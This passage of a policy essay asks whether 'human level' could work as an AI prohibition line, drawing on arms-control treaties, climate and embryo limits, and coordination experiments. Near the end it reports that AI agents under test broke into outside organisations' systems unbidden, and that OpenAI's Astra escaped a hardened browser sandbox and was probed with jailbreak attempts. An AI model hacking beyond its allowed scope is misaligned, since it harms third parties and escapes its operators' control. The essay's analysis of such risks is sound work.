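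In 1988 each government let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site, and the results broadly supported the correction for geology. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the success of these joint experiments led to the treaty's ratification in December 1990. The final arrangements provided for monitoring any test planned to exceed 50 kilotons, a third of the limit. The two sides had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would lead to consultations but would not count as violations, as the encyclopedia article *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* records.

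The Soviet Union and the United States both tested up to the 150-kiloton limit. The largest yield listed for both the Soviet tests of 1988 and the American series of 1987–88 is 150 kilotons, although officials often published only a range. When designers aim this close to a limit, a small measurement error can make a compliant test look like a violation. The limit was far more precise than "human level", but the two governments still spent more than a decade disputing whether one of them had kept to it.

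### From small tests to none

In the 1990s, negotiators in Geneva were drafting a treaty to ban all nuclear tests, but the nuclear powers wanted exceptions for very small ones. By most accounts, the United States wanted to allow about 2 kilograms of TNT equivalent, Britain about 50 kilograms, Russia 10 tonnes, and France 100 tonnes or more. Each figure suited the laboratories of the country that proposed it, and none was an obvious compromise. In August 1995, France and then the United States backed a ban with no exceptions, and the others followed.

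This is perhaps the best evidence for Schelling's argument. The countries' preferred limits differed by a factor of at least 50,000, and they agreed on zero, the one number that nobody needed to explain. But they also had other reasons to choose it. France was facing protests around the world because it had resumed testing in the Pacific, and a panel of American scientists had just advised that very small tests would be of little use for maintaining existing weapons. Zero might have been much less attractive if small tests had been more useful.

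A limit of zero also makes measurement easier. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, distinguished between detecting a small explosion with confidence and measuring its yield accurately. A limit of 150 kilotons requires accurate yield measurements, whereas under a complete ban it is usually enough to show that a nuclear explosion took place. South Korea's weather agency put North Korea's test of September 2017 at 50 to 60 kilotons, while estimates from an international network of seismic stations ranged from about 160 to 400. Experts had no doubt that the test broke a ban on all tests, though with estimates this far apart they could have argued for years about whether it broke a 150-kiloton limit.

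The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force, because nine countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Even so, North Korea is the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion since 1998. Weapons laboratories have turned to methods that stay below the treaty's line, such as computer simulations and subcritical experiments, which shock nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States has accused Russia and China of very small tests that did start one, which both deny. Seismic stations can miss explosions of that size, so the ban cannot be verified for yields just above zero. That range is narrow, and it matters less if such small tests teach weapons designers little.

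### When the limit becomes the target

A limit can become a target that everyone builds to. The Washington naval conference of 1921–22 was held mainly to stop a race in battleships. Its treaty also limited other warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, partly so that nobody could build a small battleship and call it a cruiser. Britain already had new cruisers of almost that size and didn't want to scrap them, while the United States wanted ships with enough range for the Pacific. The limits suited these existing plans and had little to do with how dangerous a cruiser was.

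Most earlier cruisers had been much smaller, with 6-inch guns. After 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy all began to build cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, which naval historians call treaty cruisers. The Washington treaty's limit had become an unhelpful focal point. Every navy knew what the others were allowed to build, so an admiral who ordered an 8,000-ton ship had to expect it to meet a 10,000-ton one. The treaty also did not restrict the number of cruisers, so navies could keep competing to build them.

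In 1930, the London Naval Treaty restricted the tonnage of American, British and Japanese cruisers and treated those with guns above 6.1 inches as a separate class. Japan then designed the Mogami class with fifteen guns of exactly 6.1 inches, in ships large enough to take 8-inch guns, which it fitted after the treaties had lapsed. Some navies also built cruisers over the 10,000-ton limit. A shipyard can calculate a ship's tonnage, but foreigners found it hard to check unless the ship entered their dock. When the Italian cruiser Gorizia put in at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, British dockyard staff could see that she was well over the limit.

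AI companies might respond to a limit in the same way. If the law allowed systems up to human level, each company would expect its competitors to build right up to that level, and a less capable system might not sell. The whole industry would then be close to the line, where one successful training run could take a system over it. A prohibition line is likely to influence what people build below it as well as above it, so it needs some margin.

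### The 20 per cent line for uranium

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, classifies uranium as highly enriched once that share reaches 20 per cent. The line goes back to the 1950s, when American officials wanted to export reactor fuel without supplying material for bombs. A weapon made from uranium below 20 per cent would be impractically heavy, and bomb designers prefer about 90 per cent. The line therefore has a physical basis, although uranium's usefulness for weapons doesn't change suddenly at 20 per cent.

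As a guide to how close a country is to a bomb, however, it is misleading. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units. If a plant turns a quantity F of feed into a quantity P of product and T of waste, the work is

P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

and x is the share of uranium-235 in each. If the plant starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.3 per cent in its waste, one kilogram of 90 per cent uranium takes about 193 units of work. The first 177 of these produce 4.6 kilograms at 20 per cent, and the last 16 bring that up to 90, with the leftovers going back in as natural uranium. The same calculation for other levels gives:

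| Enrichment reached | Work towards 90 per cent already done |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent, typical of fuel for power stations | 78 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 92 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 98 per cent |

Enriching uranium mostly means removing atoms that are not uranium-235. Out of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are not. The plant must remove 965 of those 993 to reach 20 per cent uranium-235, and only about 27 more to reach 90 per cent.

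Countries and companies have settled just below this line too. Many research reactors run on fuel enriched to 19.75 per cent, which is legally low-enriched. In 2010 Iran began enriching uranium to roughly that level, higher than ordinary reactor fuel, and said it needed the uranium for a research reactor in Tehran. In 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line on a cartoon bomb at the United Nations. Analysts took the line to mean about 240 kilograms of this material. Iran then converted part of its stock into a form less convenient for further enrichment and stayed below that amount. Israel could fairly claim that its line had worked, but Iran had still done most of the work of enriching the material to weapons grade.

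Western leaders disagreed about whether the line should be Iran having a nuclear weapon, as Obama held, or having the capability to make one, as Netanyahu held. Hymans and Gratias think Netanyahu's position assumes that a country with enough highly enriched uranium more or less has a bomb already. His line was easier to check, because inspectors can sample uranium, but it might have led to war over a country that was still some way from a weapon. Obama's line was closer to the danger, but it was harder to tell whether Iran had crossed it. Foreign Affairs' *A Redline for Iran?* (2021) estimated that Iran would probably still need a year or two to produce a weapon for a missile, and warned that inspectors didn't track that work. In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, Lebovic (2016) complained that a preference for tangible indicators had distorted the whole debate, as it had in Cold War arguments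 over numbers of missiles.

Another attempt defined the line by time. *The new red line on Iran will fail*, by Brewer and Nephew, describes how the Trump administration declared in 2019 that Iran must not shorten the year it would need to produce enough material for a bomb. Analysts cannot observe this period directly. They calculate it from the number of centrifuges, their efficiency and the existing stock, and can honestly reach different answers. Iran later began enriching to 60 per cent, and American officials came to estimate the period in weeks. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025.

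If AI ability developed like uranium enrichment, a company that stopped just short of human level would already have done most of the work needed to go far beyond it. There is no formula for checking whether AI develops this way, but the uranium case shows that distance along a scale can be a poor measure of the time and effort that remain.

### Two lines outside arms control

The best-known focal point of recent decades is probably the aim of keeping global warming below 2 °C. *Three views of two degrees* (Jaeger and Jaeger, 2010) traces the number to a passing remark that the economist William Nordhaus made in the 1970s and had forgotten by 2010. Nordhaus had reasoned that warming of more than two or three degrees would take the climate outside its range over the last several hundred thousand years, but he admitted that his way of setting a standard was "deeply unsatisfactory".

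A German government advisory council reached the same figure in 1995. It took 16.1 °C as the highest average temperature of the last warm period between ice ages and added half a degree of tolerance, for a limit of 16.6 °C. The world was then at 15.3 °C, which left 1.3 degrees of further warming. Adding the 0.7 degrees or so that had already happened gave 2.0, but this total depended on the tolerance, which the council could just as well have set at 0.4 or 0.7. The European Union adopted 2 °C the next year, and the leaders of the G8 countries endorsed it in 2009.

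Jaeger and Jaeger looked for a better justification for the 2 °C limit and did not find one. Some climate dangers suggest a lower limit and others a higher one. Nordhaus's later comparison of costs and benefits favoured warming of about 3.5 °C, while other economists' assumptions could support 2 °C. Jaeger and Jaeger defend 2 °C as a focal point and compare it to a speed limit. They valued it because people everywhere had heard of it and took it as a call to cut emissions. NRDC's *An Argument of Degree* calls this a lukewarm endorsement and cites a researcher who considers 2 °C too high because most coral reefs would die.

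The 2 °C target has succeeded much more as a shared number than in changing behaviour. *2°C* (2011), a history of the target, notes that governments could agree on it partly because it was the vaguest and least binding formulation on offer. No country breaks the target by itself, so each can endorse it and keep burning coal. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to stay well below 2 °C and to try for 1.5 °C, which shows that an established focal point can move. Global emissions kept rising, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5 °C warmer than the late nineteenth century.

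Jaeger and Jaeger already expected the world to pass 2 °C but did not think this counted against the target, because people could later remove carbon dioxide from the air, just as a speeding driver can slow down. This defence is reasonable for a danger that builds up over decades, but it would be much weaker if the first AI system above the limit could do irreversible harm.

The other civil case is the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory, which held for decades because nobody could keep embryos alive that long. A British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the limit, counted from fertilisation, in 1984. Britain made it law in 1990, and many other countries adopted it. At around 14 days an embryo develops the primitive streak, the first sign of a body with a head end and a tail end, after which it can no longer split into twins. The line was meant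 to mark a moral difference, but people who think an embryo has full rights from conception, or none until much later, never accepted that it did. But Warnock valued a rule that anyone could apply by counting days.

For a long time the rule barely restricted scientists, because embryos in the laboratory seldom survived much more than a week. In 2016 two research groups kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. Proposals to relax it soon became more serious. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its blanket opposition to growing embryos beyond 14 days, and in 2024 the British fertility regulator proposed doubling the limit to 28. Scientists also began to make embryo-like structures from stem cells, without fertilising an egg, and it was unclear whether rules written for embryos applied to them.

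Supporters of the change have reasonable grounds, including research into miscarriage. The rule also did what its authors wanted for more than 30 years, and researchers obeyed it when it first began to restrict their work. But the decades before then are weak evidence of how strong the line was. A human-level limit on AI would be in a much more difficult position from the start, because some companies already claim to have reached human level and would have products to lose.

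### Why some lines lasted

Altman devised his categories for military threats, so applying them to climate targets and embryos extends them a little beyond their intended use. But each of these lines has at least one of the weaknesses he describes.

| Line | Main weakness | What outsiders can count or detect |
|---|---|---|
| No use of nuclear weapons | Incomplete: permits building and threats | Explosions |
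| No use of chemical weapons | Imprecise at the edges, as with tear gas | Residues and injuries |
| Tests up to 150 kilotons | Arbitrary, and hard to verify at first | Seismic waves |
| No nuclear tests | Unverifiable for the tiniest tests | Seismic waves and radioactive gases |
| Cruisers up to 10,000 tons | Arbitrary, and incomplete on numbers | Tonnage and size of guns |
| Uranium below 20 per cent | Incomplete: permits most of the enrichment | Share of uranium-235 |
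| Warming below 2 °C | Incomplete: binds no country in particular | Temperature |
| Embryos up to 14 days | Incomplete: may not cover embryo-like structures | Days |

The bans on nuclear use and nuclear tests have the best records, and both forbid something altogether, which is consistent with Schelling's argument. Limits set partway along a scale, such as those on cruiser size, nuclear test yield and uranium enrichment, all led people to go right up to the limit. A human-level line would also be set partway along a scale, although it may sound distinctive.

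The lines that lasted also required states to give up fairly little. Gas was awkward to use and blew back on the army that released it, and the smallest nuclear tests had limited value. Clear lines often failed when keeping them meant giving up a large military advantage. In 1936 the main naval powers confirmed a rule that submarines must not sink a merchant ship until its crew and passengers were in a place of safety. Most people could understand the rule, and survivors could report violations. But a submarine that surfaced to give warning was easy to sink, and a German submarine torpedoed a British liner without warning on the day Britain entered the war in 1939. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. If an AI system above human level promised a great military or commercial advantage, a prohibition on it would resemble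 the submarine rule more than the test ban.

People are also more likely to remember lines that lasted than lines that failed. The 1899 Hague conference that restricted gas also prohibited dropping explosives from balloons, but hardly anyone cites that rule now. If governments drew 100 simple, recognisable lines and 20 lasted, the true success rate would be 20 per cent. But if historians remembered all 20 and only 5 of the failures, 80 per cent of the remembered lines would be successes. Nobody has a full list of the lines that governments have drawn, so these cases can suggest why a line might last, but not how often clear lines do.

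The last column of the table raises the most difficulty for human level as a prohibition line. In every row, someone can use an instrument, a laboratory or a calendar to gather evidence that doesn't depend on what the forbidden thing is called. American and Soviet scientists could narrow their disagreement by measuring the same explosions because they already agreed on what a kiloton was. Rival governments could test the same AI model side by side and still have different definitions of human level.

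## What experiments show about obvious choices and uncertain thresholds

We can't tell from history how much a line's clarity helps it survive, because states also tended to give up little by keeping the lines that lasted. In a laboratory, economists can vary one condition and hold the others fixed. They have studied two situations that resemble the choice of a prohibition line. In one, two people try to pick the same option without speaking. In the other, a group has to make sacrifices to avoid a loss that would affect every member, and may not know how much is enough.

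### Matching a partner

People match well when they don't mind which option they match on. Schelling asked 42 people to name the same side of a coin as an unseen partner, and 36 chose heads, according to *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025). Mehta, Starmer and Sugden studied this ability with paid players in *The Nature of Salience* (1994). In one game, both players saw the same circles and squares on a grid, and each had to assign the circles to squares the same way the other did. A player could join each circle to the nearest square, or give every square the same number of circles. Neither rule affected the prizes, but cues of this kind helped players match much more often than random choices would have.

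Rival governments care where a line falls, so their interests may conflict even when they want to agree. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tests the effect of a small conflict of this kind. The researchers asked people in Chicago to imagine meeting a student at either the world-famous Sears Tower or the little-known AT&T Building across the street, with an imaginary $100 for each if they went to the same place. Of 60 people, 90 per cent chose the Sears Tower, so two of them picked at random would match 82 per cent of the time. In another version, one player would get $100 and the other $101 if they met at the Sears Tower, and the reverse at the AT&T Building. Only about 60 per cent of 99 people chose the Sears Tower in that version, which lowers the chance of a match to roughly 52 per cent.

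Students also played for real money in class, with options called simply X and Y. When the prizes were unequal, player 1 earned more if both chose Y, and player 2 earned more if both chose X. Crawford (2008), in *Modeling Behavior in Novel Strategic Situations via Level-k Thinking*, gives the results:

| Smaller and larger prize | Player 1s choosing X | Player 2s choosing X | Chance that a random pair matches |
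|---|---|---|---|
| $5 and $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

A ten-cent difference in payoffs was enough to make the players do worse than if they had tossed coins. At ten cents, most players chose the option that paid the other person more, so the two often chose different options. When the difference was a dollar or more, most chose the option that paid themselves more.

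Crawford thinks most players reason only one or two steps ahead. Suppose player 1 expects player 2 to choose X, player 2's favourite, with probability p. Choosing X then earns player 1 an average of 5p dollars, and choosing Y earns 5.10 × (1 − p), so X is better if p is above 0.505. When the larger prize is $6, p has to be above 0.545. Someone who puts p at 0.52 will therefore choose X when the larger prize is $5.10 and Y when it is $6. The model fits the unequal games fairly well if 70 per cent of players reason like this and the other 30 per cent anticipate those who do. However, Crawford inferred the narrow range for p from the same results.

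### The leader and the follower

The two leading AI powers would probably have unequal payoffs too. Suppose one country is a year ahead and about to reach human level. If both stop there, the follower catches up within a year and the leader loses its advantage. A higher line would let the leader profit from its position for longer.

Governments can easily avoid deferring to each other's preferred line by asking each other what they intend. It is more likely that each will insist on its own, and the games with larger payoff differences suggest that an obvious option does little to overcome this. The follower will point out that everyone has heard of human level, while the leader has a reason to look for another well-known line. However, Crawford's players had only two options, so these games didn't test how much a distinctive line benefits when there are many alternatives that look alike.

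Higher stakes may not improve coordination. Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games*, found that players with equal payoffs chose the obvious option more often when more money was at stake, but that stake size made no difference to coordination when payoffs were unequal. This weakens the objection that people would have tried harder for more than $5, although no laboratory can offer stakes close to those of an AI treaty.

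Obvious cues work better when the game looks like dividing property. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* describes a 2013 experiment by Isoni and colleagues in which two players had bases on opposite sides of a grid and claimed valuable discs between them. If both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. People tended to claim the discs nearest their own base. This helped them agree even when one share was worth £6 and the other £5, though less than when the shares were equal. A second experiment in 2020 reproduced the finding. But nearness gives each player a separate share, as a border does, whereas a human-level line would give both countries the same limit.

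The 2025 experiment used the same grids with 100 participants but changed the rule, so that players lost only the discs that both had claimed. Under this rule, a player could never earn less by claiming everything, whatever the other did. Yet only 35 to 63 per cent of players claimed everything, depending on the game. The players' restraint is encouraging, but a prohibition line needs both countries to hold back. At those rates, between 58 and 86 per cent of random pairs would include at least one player who claimed everything.

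None of these players could talk, but in *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling* (2014), Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Tsutsui let people negotiate over the discs until a deadline. The players usually agreed on a division that wasted nothing and was as equal as possible, even if the layout suggested a different one. When two divisions met that standard equally well, they often used the layout to choose. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden's *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games* (2017) similarly found that players reason more readily about what is best for the group when the best outcome is also the most equal one.

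Human level may therefore be useful to negotiating governments mainly as a tie-breaker between limits that both sides already consider fair. If the leader would give up much more than the follower, the limit's familiarity probably won't be enough to win the leader's agreement. The follower might have to offer something in return, such as a trade concession or stricter inspections on its own territory.

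### Avoiding a shared loss

After two countries have chosen the same line, each must still prefer keeping to it to crossing it. Barrett and Dannenberg studied this problem with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). They had climate change in mind but didn't tell the players.

The students played in anonymous groups of ten. Each had €11 and could contribute up to 20 poker chips to a joint project. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed earned all ten players €0.05, but if the group's total fell short of a threshold, every player lost €15. A separate €20 payment ensured that nobody lost money overall. Each player first proposed a total for the group and pledged a contribution. Neither was binding, but everyone saw them before making one final decision. For AI,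 contributing a chip would correspond to a country giving up a little of the ability it could have built.

When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of the ten groups reached it. The other two failed because one person in each gave far less than they had pledged. All ten groups reached 150 when the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20.

Uncertainty about the threshold, by contrast, roughly halved contributions. When a computerised wheel was going to pick a threshold between 100 and 200 after everyone had contributed, the average group gave 77 chips instead of 151. Nine of the ten groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 7 per cent chance of escaping it. When both the loss and the threshold were uncertain, only three groups had any chance of escaping the loss, and the highest chance was 20 per cent.

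### Why a hidden threshold makes cheating pay

Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and each player gives 15 chips. That costs each player €6, and everyone finishes with €12.50. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves 95 cents (the euro it costs, less the 5 cents it would have earned them) but loses €15. So anyone who expects the others to pay has a strong reason to pay too. This is a coordination game, in which players only need to be confident that the others will pay. Barrett wrote in a theoretical paper that in such cases "nature herself enforces an agreement", meaning that the loss is the penalty for cheating.

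If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, an extra chip within that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the player who gives it. With the usual 5 cents, that player gets back 20 cents for an expensive chip that costs a euro, so a selfish player keeps the euro. But the chip would have been worth 20 cents to each of the ten players, or €2 in total. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better by holding back, but all are worse off if everyone does.

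The same reasoning shows how much uncertainty the players can tolerate. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range R chips wide, an expensive chip is worth buying when

15/R + 0.05 ≥ 1

which means that R can be at most about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction. They ran three new versions of the game with 300 more students and reused the 2012 results for the known threshold and the widest range.

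| Threshold | Average total proposed | Average total given | Players who gave at least what they pledged | Groups' chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 152 | 151 | 98% | 100% in eight groups, 0% in two |
| 145 to 155 | 158 | 154 | 80% | 100% in four groups, 30–80% in six |
| 140 to 160 | 161 | 117 | 55% | 0% in all ten |
| 135 to 165 | 163 | 113 | 46% | 0% in all ten |
| 100 to 200 | 166 | 77 | 18% | 7% in one group, 0% in nine |

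The second and third ranges have the same midpoint and differ by only five chips at each end, yet every group in the second had some chance of avoiding the loss and no group in the third had any. This supports the prediction, at least for students playing once for a few euros. But players gave more than the theory predicts when the range was wide, partly because the first ten chips were cheap.

Players can cooperate under greater uncertainty about the threshold when they have more to lose. If they stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the limit would be about 158 chips, and even the range from 100 to 200 would satisfy the formula. Nobody can estimate the danger level of AI to within a few per cent, but a government that believed superintelligence might destroy it could have enough reason to hold back with only a vague idea of where the danger begins.

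That argument is sound only if governments agree that the loss would be enormous. The students all knew what they stood to lose, while Ball and Tegmark, debating the same technology, gave probabilities of disaster that differed by a factor of thousands. The students also knew that every threshold within the range was equally likely, whereas governments don't know the odds with AI. In later experiments, players cooperated least when they didn't know these odds, although groups did better if some members showed early that they were willing to contribute.

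*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that people cooperate more when they know a threshold exists, even if they don't know where it is, than when there is none. A warning that AI has a danger level may therefore encourage some restraint even if nobody knows where that level is.

### Whether an agreed line would restore cooperation

The students in the groups that knew the threshold knew where the catastrophe lay. Governments that adopted a clear line, such as human level, would not be in the same position, because they would know what the rule was but be as uncertain as before about where the danger lay. A country that went slightly past human level would have no particular reason to expect a disaster at that point, so fear of disaster wouldn't keep it behind the line.

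The 2014 results come close to testing this. In the game with a threshold between 140 and 160, 69 per cent of players proposed a total of 160, the lowest amount certain to be safe, and 64 per cent pledged 16 chips, an equal share of it. They agreed more closely than players in the 145-to-155 game, where 48 per cent proposed 160 and 53 per cent pledged 16. Yet only 33 per cent of players in the 140-to-160 game gave 16, and every group in that game failed. Most of these players had chosen the same clear, safe line, but many then gave less than it required because they could earn more that way.

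Real governments might do better than the students. The students exchanged numbers once, without discussion, and played anonymously, so nobody could shame a cheat afterwards or refuse to deal with them in the next round. Governments meet again, and one that breaks its word on AI may lose out in trade or military talks. But the ten students had identical budgets and prizes, which made an equal share an obvious choice, and they probably came from much more similar backgrounds than officials in Washington and Beijing. It is hard to say which differences matter more.

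The danger from AI may also differ from the one in these games, where the chips add up and a generous player can make up for a mean one. If a single system above the danger level is enough to cause a catastrophe, nine cautious countries can't make up for a reckless tenth. In the game with a known threshold, one person was enough to cause each of the two failures, which suggests how fragile an agreement could be if it depends on every country.

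### Penalties for crossing the line

A line can help even when the danger is uncertain, if crossing it brings its own penalty. In the game with a threshold between 100 and 200, the ten players can remove the risk entirely by giving 20 chips each. If they agree to do so, a player who secretly keeps the ten expensive chips still gains €8, after allowing for the 10 per cent chance of the loss that this creates. A fine of more than €8 for giving fewer than 20 chips would make cheating unprofitable. To impose it, the players would need to know only who had broken the rule, not where the threshold was.

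If the players catch only half of the cheats, the fine has to exceed €16 to deter cheating, and if they catch one in ten, it has to exceed €80. A line that is easy to recognise therefore makes a given penalty more effective. Human level may provide much less of this advantage, because a government that expects its rival to dispute every verdict may doubt that anyone will ever impose the penalty.

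Barrett and Dannenberg recommend penalties of this kind. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Neither of their experiments tested such a penalty, but other researchers have tested parts of the idea. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Fehr and Gächter let members of four-person groups pay to reduce each other's earnings. Contributions to a common fund fell over ten rounds when players could not punish each other, and were much higher when they could. However, that game had no catastrophe and no agreed line, and each player decided whom to punish.

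People may also be slow to choose an agreement that gives everyone a reason to comply. In *Tipping Versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (2017), Barrett and Dannenberg let groups choose between a prisoner's dilemma with the highest possible earnings and a game with a lower maximum in which each player would want to contribute once enough others did. Groups earned more when they chose the second game, yet many repeatedly chose the first. Governments could make the same mistake by signing an ambitious ban with no penalties when a more modest one with penalties would achieve more.

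No published experiment appears to combine an agreed line, a penalty for crossing it and a danger threshold at an unknown location. Such an experiment would be cheap to run. Researchers could add a fine to the game with a threshold between 100 and 200, give one player more to lose from stopping than the others, and let the players argue about whether someone had crossed the line.

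## How far human level lies from the danger

The players in Barrett and Dannenberg's games knew the range in which the threshold lay. With AI, nobody even knows whether the danger level is above or below human level. A system that is mediocre at most work might already be dangerous if it is good enough at one harmful skill. Danger might begin at about human level, if AI can then take over improving AI. It might begin much later, or depend less on a system's ability than on how many copies are running and what they can access.

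### Danger below human level

Computer security offers the strongest evidence that danger can come before AI reaches human level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had critical hacking abilities. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), it placed Astra at the Critical level of its safety framework, a level none of its earlier models had reached.

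A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also meets the definition if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protected area and ran commands on the computer itself. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

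Astra was less impressive on ordinary workplace tasks. A ban on AI that exceeds people "across most domains" might therefore have allowed a model that its developer considered critically dangerous in one domain. The ban would then be under-inclusive, unless the harm clause in the Sanders–Casar bill applied.

However, a Critical rating describes an ability, which need not lead to catastrophe. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release on 3 September, specifies that the model can do these things "with the right tools and access". OpenAI also believes that its safeguards reduce the risk enough for release. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who made five would have about a 36 per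 cent chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once, so preventing misuse also depends heavily on the monitoring behind them.

OpenAI graded its own model, and an alarming grade also makes a product look powerful. But the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, which suggests it took the grade seriously.

AI agents below that level did real damage in several incidents in 2026. Agents that developers were testing broke into the systems of outside organisations, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes these break-ins as part of the background to the autumn's calls for a slowdown. According to OpenAI, Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face break-in, so models without a Critical rating were able to carry it out. The damage fell far short of a catastrophe, but nobody had told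 the agents to attack those organisations.

The evidence from biology is less alarming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models, with the models' usual safety filters turned off.

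Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The models had outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, so an inspector who relied on those tests would have expected a much larger benefit. But the models often recommended the wrong materials. Participants with AI found it less helpful over the weeks, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

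But only nine people finished, too few for the trial to detect anything except a very large effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI severely hindering people or more than doubling their success rate. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the interval of 0.74 to 2.62 still includes no benefit. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

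The trial is therefore modest evidence that AI below human level was not yet very dangerous when used by novices in mid-2025. It doesn't show how much AI would help a trained biologist, who struggles with different things. AI models have improved a lot since then, but no newer trial of this kind appears to be public.

### AI research at about human level

The argument that danger begins near human level goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so it could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion" and explains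 why it doesn't necessarily follow.

Good's machine is far above human level, so his argument needs another premise to place the danger at human level. The usual one is that a system only as good as a competent AI researcher would be enough, because a company could run thousands of copies day and night. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that AI that fully builds its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. People would have less time to examine each new system and would rely on the previous one to have built it safely.

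Whether such a process would keep speeding up by itself depends on how strongly each improvement leads to the next. In the basic model of Cunningham and colleagues, AI progress feeds itself, with the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power held fixed, when

a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage change in the rate of discovery when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient. It is below 1 if ideas become harder to find. The term b is the percentage change in the rate of discovery when AI becomes 1 per cent more capable, and c is the percentage gain in capability when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient. If a is 0.4 and b × c is 0.5, then a + b × c is 0.9 and progress gradually slows down. If b × c rises to 0.7, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates without more people or computers.

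Good in effect assumed that the total would be above 1. But b could fall if AI can't do some parts of research, such as choosing which experiments are worth running, or if there isn't enough computing power to run them. In industries from farming to semiconductors, a alone is well below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate from public data, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimated that each point has made it about 9 per cent more productive since coding agents appeared.

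Each round of improvement then leads to another roughly 60 per cent as large (9/15). A 10 per cent improvement leads to a further 6 per cent, then 3.6 per cent, and so on, adding up to about 25 per cent before the process dies away. At the 15 per cent threshold, each round would be as large as the last, so the process would continue. The paper calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and suggests that the gain per point has been rising.

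### What has happened at Anthropic

Anthropic has published more than most developers about how much of its research AI does. In August 2026, its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Leading a task means completing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

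The 26 per cent is a share of the work, not a gain in speed. If Claude did that share instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, so the real gain could be larger, but someone still has to supervise it. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports Anthropic's finding that agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. If they didn't need that input, the same agents might do up to five times as much, assuming the company had the computing power. The last steps towards autonomy could therefore matter more than the earlier ones.

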